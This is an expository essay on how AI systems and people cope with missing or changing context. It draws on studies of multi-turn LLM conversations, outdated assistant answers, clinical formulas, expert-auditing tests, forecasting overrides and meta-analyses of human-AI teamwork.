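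In July 2026, Tack, Laban and Neville tested something closer to a real change of context in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Their simulated users also revised details and switched tasks. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, mention being vegan, change New York to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. The final request was always equivalent to a task from an existing test, so the researchers could check the answer automatically. GPT 5.5 solved 198 of 200 elementary maths problems when it saw them whole, but only 161 when they came through a conversation with six such changes.

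Progress differed by task. On maths, GPT 5.5 did not improve on the older GPT 5.1 and 5.2, which scored 82 and 83 per cent after the changes. On repairing software, GPT 5.5 lost only 6 points, from 86 to 80, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2. Some other models scored zero on the same tasks, but Tack and colleagues explain that at least some of these had run out of tool calls, so their scores are not good evidence of misunderstanding. A programming agent can rerun tests after each change, which may help it recover from mistakes.

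*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), from City University of Hong Kong, argues instead that models are able enough but misread what users intend. It reports much smaller losses when a second program rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Misread intentions seem to be only part of the problem, however. Laban and colleagues also tried ending the conversation with a message that restated every piece of the instruction, which left little about the user's intention to misread. GPT-4o's score then rose from 59 to 77 per cent, well short of the 93 per cent it scored with the original instruction. Its earlier wrong answers were still in its input and probably misled it.

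### Answers that have gone out of date

The world can change without any sign of it in the conversation. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20 per cent. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. An earlier BBC study found that assistants described Rishi Sunak as prime minister after he had left office.

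These results are for the 2025 consumer versions, and the 20 per cent includes invented details as well as outdated ones, so it does not measure how often answers were out of date. The question "Who is the Pope?" is hard because its wording was the same in March and June, and text from before April 2025 overwhelmingly supports the answer "Francis".

Models do better when the request itself shows that their information may not cover it. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether they notice faulty requests for recommendations. On average, they detected 77 per cent of requests that needed information outside the supplied data, such as something more recent, but only 10 per cent of those where the user had left out a condition or preference. A model can tell from a request for this week's films that last month's list is too old, but it has no such sign when a user forgets to mention a nut allergy or a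 budget.

Even without detecting a change, a machine can estimate the chance that its information is out of date. If an office changes hands at random, every five years on average, an answer about who holds it that was correct a year ago has about an 18 per cent chance of being wrong today. A system with access to the date and the age of its information could use such estimates to decide when to search, for example for the pope's name but not for the boiling point of water.

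### Interpreting speech as it happens

Live interpreters have to keep up with changes in context and cannot go back and revise. By some measures, machines already translate speech as accurately as human interpreters. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) cites one comparison in which machines scored higher on standard measures, which reward similarity to a reference translation. Users still tend to prefer a human interpreter.

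*Bridging the Usability Gap* (Fantinuoli, 2026) illustrates the difference with a business meeting. The system gets the names and figures right, but it is two turns behind and can't identify what a speaker means by "this proposal". It also flattens the tone listeners would use to judge whether a decision is tentative or final. By the time listeners hear "this proposal", the meeting may have moved on to another document, much as the doctor's "second option" came to mean a different plan. Human interpreters also lag, typically by two to five seconds, but they can see which document the speaker is pointing at.

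Interpreters also tell people when they are unsure. Sperber and colleagues give the example of an interpreter who says the speaker "may have said 'revenue'". An interpreter may also ask the speaker to repeat something, or correct "million" to "billion" when the context makes the slip obvious. Fantinuoli writes that current systems usually produce the most likely wording in a fluent voice, so listeners aren't warned when a passage is doubtful.

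Both papers draw mainly on research about human interpreters, and neither measures how often these failures occur. Most of what they describe seems possible to build. Sperber and colleagues suggest that models that accept long inputs could keep track of a whole event, and models that handle images could use slides and gestures. Deciding when to interrupt a tense negotiation to ask what someone meant may be harder, because the interruption itself affects the negotiation.

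### Monitors, searches, doubts and questions

Drift monitors are programs that compare new data with old. They can detect a change across many cases, such as an older population or a fall in the number of flags, but they are little use for detecting a change in one patient, such as someone who has stopped eating. If a monitor checks forty columns of data a day and reports any difference that would occur by chance in a given column one day in twenty, it will raise about two false alarms a day. The clinic can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then detect real changes later.

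Search can supply the pope's name, because newspapers have printed it, but it helps less when a conversation has gone astray. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models seven ways of searching a collection of documents, and then revealed each question piece by piece. Answer quality fell by 11.7 per cent on average. Part of the loss came from the searches, since a conversational clue makes a poor search query. But even when the system found every relevant passage, answers from the piecemeal conversations scored 11.6 points lower out of 100, because the models failed to put the evidence together. The loss varied a good deal, and Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average.

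A search also cannot reveal what a user forgot to say. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search at length and write reports with citations. They collected 176 cases in which researchers had added something to a question after seeing an answer, most often a limit such as a period or a place, and then removed similar details from test questions. The agents' reports fitted the original need significantly less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. The agents searched more widely and filled the gaps with assumptions from training. Even when they identified missing information, they often went ahead without asking for it.

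Calibrated doubt means that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it reports 70 per cent confidence, it should be right about 70 per cent of the time. This helps with hard cases in a familiar setting, but calibration can fail without warning when the setting changes. The software's 69 per cent confidence in a flag was correct on the ward, but it would still report 69 per cent at the flu clinic, where the correct figure was 16. If someone enters the fact that only 2 per cent of the clinic's patients have the disorder, the software can correct its confidence immediately. Calibrated doubt therefore works best with a monitor that detects the change of setting or a person who knows about it.

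Asking a person is the only one of these remedies that can reveal a purpose or preference nobody has recorded. Models differ widely in how readily they ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through. By then an agent may have done a lot of work on the wrong task.

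*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that as models asked users more questions, results often levelled off or got worse, partly because the answers added irrelevant material to the input. A model trained in the study to ask only questions that matter to the task and that the user can answer matched GPT-5's success rate. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

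The user's answer to a question can also be wrong. In one task in *PersonaCUABench*, the agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. The simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. Given the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. An agent that had looked at the site first could have offered 2024 as the only choice, so searching and asking work better together than alone. Questions also affect how people judge an assistant. *Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes feeling understood from receiving a correct answer, and someone who has answered three thoughtful questions may be less inclined to check the result.

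### How well people notice

People also miss changes, even large ones. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a man stopped passers-by to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between them, and another man took the first man's place behind it. About half of the passers-by kept giving directions without noticing. They were concentrating on the route and had no reason to expect a new listener.

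The habits that help people understand each other in conversation can also hide misunderstandings. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) notes that people easily take silence for agreement, and that someone may appear to accept a statement while misunderstanding it. It describes pairs of people who discuss a route using slightly different maps. They can seem to agree about a landmark while each has a different one in mind, and neither asks about it because nothing seems unclear. This happens particularly when one map shows more landmarks of the same kind than the other.

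People also struggle to notice gradual changes across many cases. Suppose a doctor sees 25 patients a month with dizziness and abnormal salt levels. Before the fasting diet became popular, about five of them had a kidney disorder, and now about three do. She could not distinguish this drop from chance. A program that counted confirmed diagnoses among 1,000 such patients would record a fall from 200 to about 117, which is far too large to attribute to chance. But the program would have to wait for those diagnoses, while the doctor might hear about the diet from the first patient she sees.

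## Whether people know relevant facts that the machine lacks

A doctor who hears about the fasting diet from her first patient of the day knows something that her software does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl described this advantage in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), with an example that researchers still call the broken-leg case. As he later told it, a sociologist uses a formula based on Professor X's age, subject and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 0.90. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg, and any sensible sociologist would abandon the formula. Broken legs are so rare that there were none in the cases the sociologist used to build it.

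Meehl mostly argued against relying on human judgement, although people often cite his broken-leg story in its defence. His book reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. In every study the formula did at least as well, even though many of the formulas were not the best available. He agreed that a broken leg justifies overriding the formula, but warned that clinicians find such exceptions too often.

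Suppose the formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. Of the 100 who stay at home, 10 have a broken leg. Someone who changes only those 10 predictions raises the number of correct ones from 900 to 910. If she also changes the predictions for 50 people who have a headache or have quarrelled with a friend, and 40 of those go anyway, she corrects 10 more predictions but makes 40 wrong. That leaves 880 correct, fewer than the formula got right by itself.

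The headaches may still be evidence. Before she hears about a headache, the odds that someone will go are 9 to 1. If headaches are three times as common among people who stay at home, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the best prediction is still that the person will go. A fact reverses the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common among those who stay at home, and few facts are. In a 1996 article with William Grove, Meehl pointed out that a broken leg is unusual evidence because anyone can check it and it keeps almost everybody at home, whatever their personality.

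### What a few chosen facts are worth

Meehl's warning leaves open how often people know something as useful as a broken leg. Iakovlev and Liang approach this with a model of a patient who can choose between a doctor and a machine. The patient has a condition of severity y, which depends on n yes-or-no facts about him:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

The doctor and the machine both have the standard facts, such as symptoms and laboratory tests. Other facts might include the patient's religious practices, his finances and the data from his watch. The machine receives a large share of these other facts, but the same ones for every patient. The doctor has a smaller share, which can differ from patient to patient because she learns them in conversation. Each evaluator then estimates y as the average severity among everyone who matches the patient on the facts available to that evaluator.

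Iakovlev and Liang assume that the conversation goes as well as it possibly could, instead of modeling it. The doctor therefore hears whichever facts benefit the patient most, and the value of context is the improvement this brings over an evaluator who sees only the standard facts.

For some rules f, the value is large. Suppose that severity is 1 if x₁ and x₂ are the same and −1 if they differ, and that the doctor already knows x₁. Until she learns x₂, her estimate is 0. The patient can tell her x₂ in one sentence, and she then knows the severity exactly. The patient's fast is this kind of fact, because it changes what the dizziness means.

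But the patient in the model does not know the rule f, so he does not know which non-standard facts matter or in which direction. Iakovlev and Liang prove that the value of context, averaged over the rules he considers possible, shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows.

For example, suppose there are 20 facts, none of them standard, and each of the 1,048,576 combinations has its own severity, unrelated to the others. The doctor learns two facts, so she has to average over the 262,144 combinations that fit them. The patient can choose those two facts in 190 ways, but his choice hardly matters, because averages of so many unrelated numbers are almost the same. The machine learns 18 facts, which leaves four combinations, including the patient's own. If the severities follow a bell curve, the machine's knowledge reduces the average squared error by a quarter, while the doctor's reduces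 it by less than 1 per cent, even with the best two facts.

As the number of facts, n, grows, the number of possible conversations rises very fast, which helps the doctor. But she also has to average over more combinations, and the effect of this grows faster and outweighs the benefit. In Iakovlev and Liang's main example, the doctor sees 10 per cent of the facts and the machine sees 90 per cent. A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should then prefer the machine once there are at least 14 facts, though the inequality printed in the paper already holds from 12. The result still holds if the patient chooses what to disclose and the doctor treats that choice as evidence.

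The preference reverses when the person's payoff is concave, meaning that each further increase in the evaluation is worth less to him than the last. Suppose a worker's daily wage equals the employer's estimate of his worth, which is $100 or $400 with equal chance, and he values a wage at its square root. An evaluator who learns his true worth pays him $100 or $400, which he values at (10 + 20)/2 = 15 on average. An evaluator who learns nothing pays every worker $250, which he values at about 15.8. He prefers the human evaluator because she knows less about him, so the reversal is not evidence that people interpret cases better.

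The theorem can fail when few facts matter. If only ten facts bear on how well an applicant would do a job, he can mention all ten at an interview, and the value of context may be large. The theorem can also fail when people know in advance what a fact means. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear accident and knows that this raises his risk of thyroid disease, so he does not have to pick facts blindly from a long list.

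The fast and the broken leg are both cases like Chernobyl. Doctors know what fasting does to the blood, so the theorem does not apply to the example Iakovlev and Liang use to introduce it. It applies better to something like a kidney scan, where the signs of disease may be spread over thousands of points that nobody has named. Iakovlev and Liang add that if researchers work out which features of the scan matter and name them, a patient or a doctor may be able to state them in a few sentences.

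The model also keeps the rule f fixed. The doctor may know facts the machine was not given, but what each fact means never changes, so the model covers missing context, not changing context. When the government altered the walking test, f itself changed. The theorem gives no reason to expect either the official or the machine to learn of such a change first.

### Testing whether experts add information

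Someone has to check what people know in a given kind of work, because the theorem depends on it. Comparing an expert's accuracy with the machine's can mislead, because an expert may know something valuable that the machine lacks and still be less accurate if she uses the rest of the record badly.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that avoids this problem. X and Y again stand for the machine's inputs and the outcome, and Ŷ is the expert's judgement. If she adds nothing to the record, then among cases with the same X her judgement should be no guide to the outcome. In symbols, the hypothesis is

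Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. Data that contradict it suggest that the expert uses something outside the record, and that no algorithm limited to the same record could fully replace her.

The procedure, called ExpertTest, looks for pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical records. For each pair, a coin toss decides whether to swap the expert's two judgements. The procedure then counts her errors in the shuffled data and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times. If she knew nothing beyond the record, the swaps should not increase her errors on average, because she could not tell apart two patients with matching records. If nearly every shuffle increases her errors, she was telling apart patients whose records look the same.

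Suppose a doctor has seen eight pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair she admitted one patient and sent the other home, and one of the two became seriously ill. She admitted the right patient in seven pairs and the wrong one in the eighth. After shuffling, each pair is equally likely to be right or wrong. All eight come out right in 1 shuffle in 256, and exactly seven in 8 shuffles in 256. ExpertTest counts ties as half on average, so the p-value is

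(1 + 8/2)/256 = 5/256, or about 0.02.

Luck alone would rarely produce a record as good as hers. Pairs in which she made the same decision for both patients provide no evidence, because swapping identical decisions changes nothing.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for features such as blood pressure, pulse and fainting. About 42 per cent of the patients turned out to need hospital care, because they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or came back within 30 days of being sent home.

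| Who was admitted | Share of patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Patients who needed a hospital and were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Using it with a cut-off of 1, which guidelines accept, would have missed slightly more of the patients in danger but kept fewer of the others in hospital unnecessarily. A cut-off of 7 gives the most correct decisions, but no hospital would want it because more than a quarter of the patients who need treatment would be sent home.

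Yet the doctors knew things that were not included in the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in 2 (p < 0.001). A hospital that looked only at accuracy might have replaced the doctors with the score and lost this information without noticing.

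The result concerns only what the doctors knew beyond the score's nine inputs. Alur and colleagues mention that the score leaves out blood-thinning drugs, which can make bleeding much worse. A machine that received the list of medicines might have had as much relevant information as the doctors did.

A doctor's decision can also affect the outcome that the researchers use to judge it. Suppose two identical patients would both stop bleeding without help. If the doctor admits one and a specialist treats him urgently to be safe, he is counted as having needed a hospital and her decision is counted as correct. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is small here, because a different doctor decides on the treatment and the hospitals record who comes back, but they still list it as a limitation of the method.

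### How much the extra information is worth

ExpertTest can detect extra information, but it doesn't show how much that information improves decisions. In 956 of the 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to the number of errors. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) directly measures how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with both parties' information than with one party's alone.

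They illustrate their definitions with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. Suppose the machine forecasts a 40 per cent chance of rain every day. The average loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30 with the umbrella and 0.4 × 100 = 40 without it, so an ideal decision-maker always carries it. Now suppose a neighbour who watches the sky can tell days with a 70 per cent chance of rain from equally common days with a 10 per cent chance. The decision-maker then carries the umbrella on the first kind of day, for an average loss of 15, and leaves it at home on the second, for an average loss of 10. The overall average loss falls from 30 to 12.5, so the neighbour's knowledge is worth 17.5 a day.

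If she could only tell days with a 45 per cent chance of rain from days with a 35 per cent chance, her knowledge would not help her decide, because the best choice would be to carry the umbrella on both. The knowledge would still be real, and ExpertTest would detect it given enough days. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a patient slept badly may be able to estimate the risk slightly better but have no reason to change the treatment.

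Guo and colleagues applied their measure to chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports. The task was to predict the results of two blood tests that doctors use to look for heart trouble. The models' predictions and the reports each contained useful information that the other lacked. The radiologists had not written their reports to predict blood tests, so the comparison probably understates what they could have contributed if asked.

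### Experiments that give people an extra fact

In many laboratory studies, people could not have known more than the machine, because the researchers showed both the same information. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, object that such designs artificially hold people back. At work, a doctor sees how a patient looks and a judge hears a defendant speak. If an experiment removes these advantages and then finds that people add nothing, its design is partly responsible for that result.

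In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Patrick Hemmer and colleagues asked participants to estimate house prices with the help of a model that used a table of features. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have. Those participants adjusted the model's estimates well enough to beat both the model alone and people alone. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026), later work by Hemmer and colleagues identified differences in information and ability as two sources of such gains.

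The experiment shows that people can use a useful extra fact when they have one. It does not show how often an estate agent or a doctor has such a fact, because the researchers chose one that mattered and gave it to the participants. They also made clear what information the participants had and the model lacked.

People at work often do not know what information the machine has. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) tested whether telling them would help. Participants priced 24 houses in an unnamed American town using a model that lacked some of the most predictive features. For the first half, they saw the true price after each guess. Prompts about the information the model lacked changed how participants combined its estimate with their own knowledge, but did not reliably improve their estimates.

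Guo and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the machine had the extra facts. They had 421 people price 12 houses each, first alone and then with a model's help. Two of each house's six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, had meaningless labels, so people could hardly interpret them. One model used all six features and the other used only the four that people understood. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs until the two models were about equally accurate.

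Help from the better-informed model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, and help from the other model reduced it by 6.0, a small difference for two extra features. The difference grew when the screen highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, with reductions of 6.9 and 5.3 points. So an extra fact may help little unless the other party knows where the extra knowledge lies. This was again a favourable setting, since Guo and colleagues built the difference in information into the design and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

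### Planners, managers and judges

Outside the laboratory, people have to judge for themselves whether they know a relevant fact that the machine lacks. Planners at companies that supply shops and pharmacies do this every week. A program forecasts how much of each product customers will buy, and the planners change the forecast when they know about something exceptional, such as a promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four such companies with what customers bought.

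In three of the four companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues attributed to optimism.

The difference in size probably arises because planners make large changes when they know something definite. If a supermarket chain has told them that it will stop stocking a shampoo, which the program could not have known, they might cut the forecast from 1,000 bottles to 600. A planner who raises it from 1,000 to 1,030 because last week went well is probably reacting to sales that the program has already counted. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) draws on the same research to advise that forecasters make too many changes and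 should make them only for good reasons.

Hiring managers seem to do worse when they overrule a test more often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test, and might have had good reason to, since they met the applicants. Those who overruled it more often ended up with employees who left sooner. An interview gives a manager more information than the test does, but much of it may be unrelated to how long someone stays.

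Some people can improve on a machine's results even when people on average do not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the rest did better. A court that banned overrides would get better decisions overall but lose what that minority knows. If it let every judge override, it would keep that knowledge but get worse decisions from most of them. The court would do best to identify the judges whose overrides improve decisions, using its records of past overrides and of what the defendants went on to do.

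### Child-welfare screeners

Telephone screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from the county's records about the family. The score does not take into account what the caller tells the screener, such as that a child has a fresh burn.

For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, and evidently some of the scores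 did not fit that information.

This is some of the better evidence that people in ordinary work can catch a machine result that lacks relevant facts. But the correct records were already on the county's computers, so it does not show that people needed private information to catch the errors. A second program that recalculated the scores, as the researchers later did, would have caught the same errors.

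In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied four years of decisions in the same county. If the county had followed the score alone, it would have investigated reports about Black and white children at rates that differed by 20 per cent. With screeners deciding, the difference was 9 per cent. In interviews, screeners said they weighed the particular allegation and allowed for what they saw as the score's limitations. The smaller disparity does not show that screeners predicted better, and the results on accuracy were less clear. Screeners may have known more about these families, or they may have had aims besides prediction that the score was never meant to measure. Rastogi and colleagues treat such differences in aims as a separate reason why people and machines decide differently.

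### What stays private when machines read notes

Almost all of this evidence compares people with machines that use a fixed set of inputs. The bleeding score had nine, and the image models used only the image. Some of what doctors knew and these machines lacked, such as the use of blood thinners, was written in the doctors' notes, which language models can read. Jiang, Liu and colleagues trained a language model on the notes of a New York hospital system (*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, 2023). It predicted readmission, death in hospital and three other outcomes better than conventional models that used structured fields.

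If a patient tells her doctor about her fast, software that transcribes the consultation can receive that information at the same moment. In Meehl's time, much of the private context was private only because typing it into a machine was too much trouble.

Recording has limits that better models do not remove. A patient may tell his doctor how much he drinks only if she agrees not to write it down, because he fears that an insurer will read it. If he knows that software is listening, he may not tell her at all. Then the machine doesn't get the fact, and neither does the doctor, who would have heard it without the software. A screener who hears a child crying in the background of a call could more easily share that fact with a machine, since the call already passes through a computer.

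Some knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may feel that a patient is getting worse without being able to say what she has noticed. But she can rate her concern from one to ten, and a program can use that rating as an input. Iakovlev and Liang note that tools that take in a human judgement have had more success in improving accuracy than arrangements in which people receive an algorithm's advice and then decide. If this holds up, a hospital may need the nurse's judgement but still leave it to the program to combine it with the other data.

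Recent events are likely to stay private longest, if only for a few hours. Professor X broke his leg this afternoon, and his doctor knew before any database recorded it. She can message the sociologist, or the formula if it accepts messages, but she must first realise that somebody is relying on a prediction about the professor's evening.

Alur and colleagues' test is also hard to repeat with modern systems, because no two patients have identical notes and so there are no natural pairs to swap. Alur and colleagues suggest training one model on the record alone and another on the record plus the expert's judgement, then comparing their predictions on new cases. Guo and colleagues use a similar method, which they showed on radiology reports can handle free text. A hospital could run such a comparison every year, as its software becomes able to read more, to see how much its doctors still add.

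As machines use more information, people also find it harder to tell what is missing. With the old clinic software, the doctor knew that the form had no box for fasting, so she could safely correct a score of 0.20 to 0.05. Suppose the new software uses the nurse's note to account for fasting and returns 0.05. If the doctor does not know this and remembers only that scores for fasting patients come out four times too high, she will divide by four again and put the risk at about 0.01.

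## Whether people read machine results well

The doctor who divided the risk by four a second time knew a relevant fact, but her figure was still worse than the software's. An extra fact helps only if the person can also judge when a machine result is already right. Researchers have tested this judgement in hundreds of experiments, mostly by comparing people working alone with people working with an AI system.

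### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a doctor and a program each decide which of 100 patients have a kidney disorder. Alone, the doctor is right about 70 patients and the program about 80. Their answers overlap like this:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

Now the doctor sees the program's answers before she decides. Where the two agree, she keeps her answer, which is right for 56 patients and wrong for 6. That leaves 38 disagreements for her to settle. If she settles 20 of them correctly, she is right about 76 patients in all. This is augmentation, because she does better with the program than without it. It is not synergy, which requires

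doctor with program > max(doctor alone, program alone).

She would have been right about 80 patients if she had sided with the program every time. To achieve synergy, she has to settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements correctly, which requires recognising some of the program's 14 mistakes without rejecting too many of its 24 correct answers.

People read machine results well in some tasks and poorly in others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people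 who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the machine.

### The average results

In the meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If test scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points.

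On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), which is called augmentation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), so on average there was no synergy.

The negative figure comes from only 54 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, compared with 451 experiments for the positive one. Most researchers did not report how the AI scored alone, so their experiments could not show whether people made its results worse. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

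The experiments' results also varied widely, and about 93 per cent of the variation in each comparison came from real differences between effects, not chance. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular workplace. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task, whether the pair was compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. They examined many features separately without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

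AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. Another agent, built on a different company's model, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. However, a check of 30 papers could find no errors even if almost one paper in ten had them. The researchers' own checks were equally small.

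Their earlier meta-analysis found the same pattern in 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older AI that did not generate text or images. People working with AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.64, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. The two analyses share almost no papers, so the later one is a fairly independent confirmation of the earlier one.

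The 2024 analysis also found that the outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). If this pattern holds, a hospital that has benefited from having doctors review a program's results may start to get worse results from that review than from the program alone once the program becomes better than the doctors, even if the doctors are as skilled as before.

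### Tasks in which nothing changes

In the 2024 analysis, about 85 per cent of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine", and about 10 per cent came from tasks in which they created something. Researchers usually mark choices from fixed options against an answer key set beforehand. *AutoAnalysis* gives no comparable figures, and neither analysis includes a count of experiments in which the facts, purpose or stakes could change between the machine's answer and its use.

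Such changes seem to be rare in experiments, at least in medicine. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks. In a static written case, the patient's situation cannot change after a test, as it would if she stopped eating the day after her blood test.

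So the averages mainly measure how well people use a machine's answer when it still refers to the current situation, not how well they notice when it no longer does. People improved on weaker machines in the 2024 analysis, but that result may not apply to machines that become the weaker partner after a change. The machines in the analysis were weaker from the start, and the participants had no earlier experience of better results to unlearn.

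Suppose a change on the ward reduces the program's correct answers from 80 in 100 patients to 50, while a doctor working alone would still get 70 right. If she has learned to side with the program whenever they disagree, she will now get only 50 right, 20 fewer than if she used her own judgement, although the habit gave her better results before the change. Whether she drops it depends on how soon she finds out about the change, which experiments with a fixed context do not measure.

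### Accepting wrong results and discounting right ones

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. The opposite of automation bias is under-reliance, in which people give a correct result too little weight.

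In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that their accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

In the same year, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray raises the odds of a disease from 1:1 to 4:1. If the radiologist and the program both rely only on that shadow, the odds are still 4:1 when they agree, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice would put them at 16:1. So the same radiologist could trust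 the program too little when it disagrees with her and too much when it agrees.

Better machines can make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

The clinical trials are more encouraging than the radiology experiments, although few show synergy. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly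 beat the AI alone.

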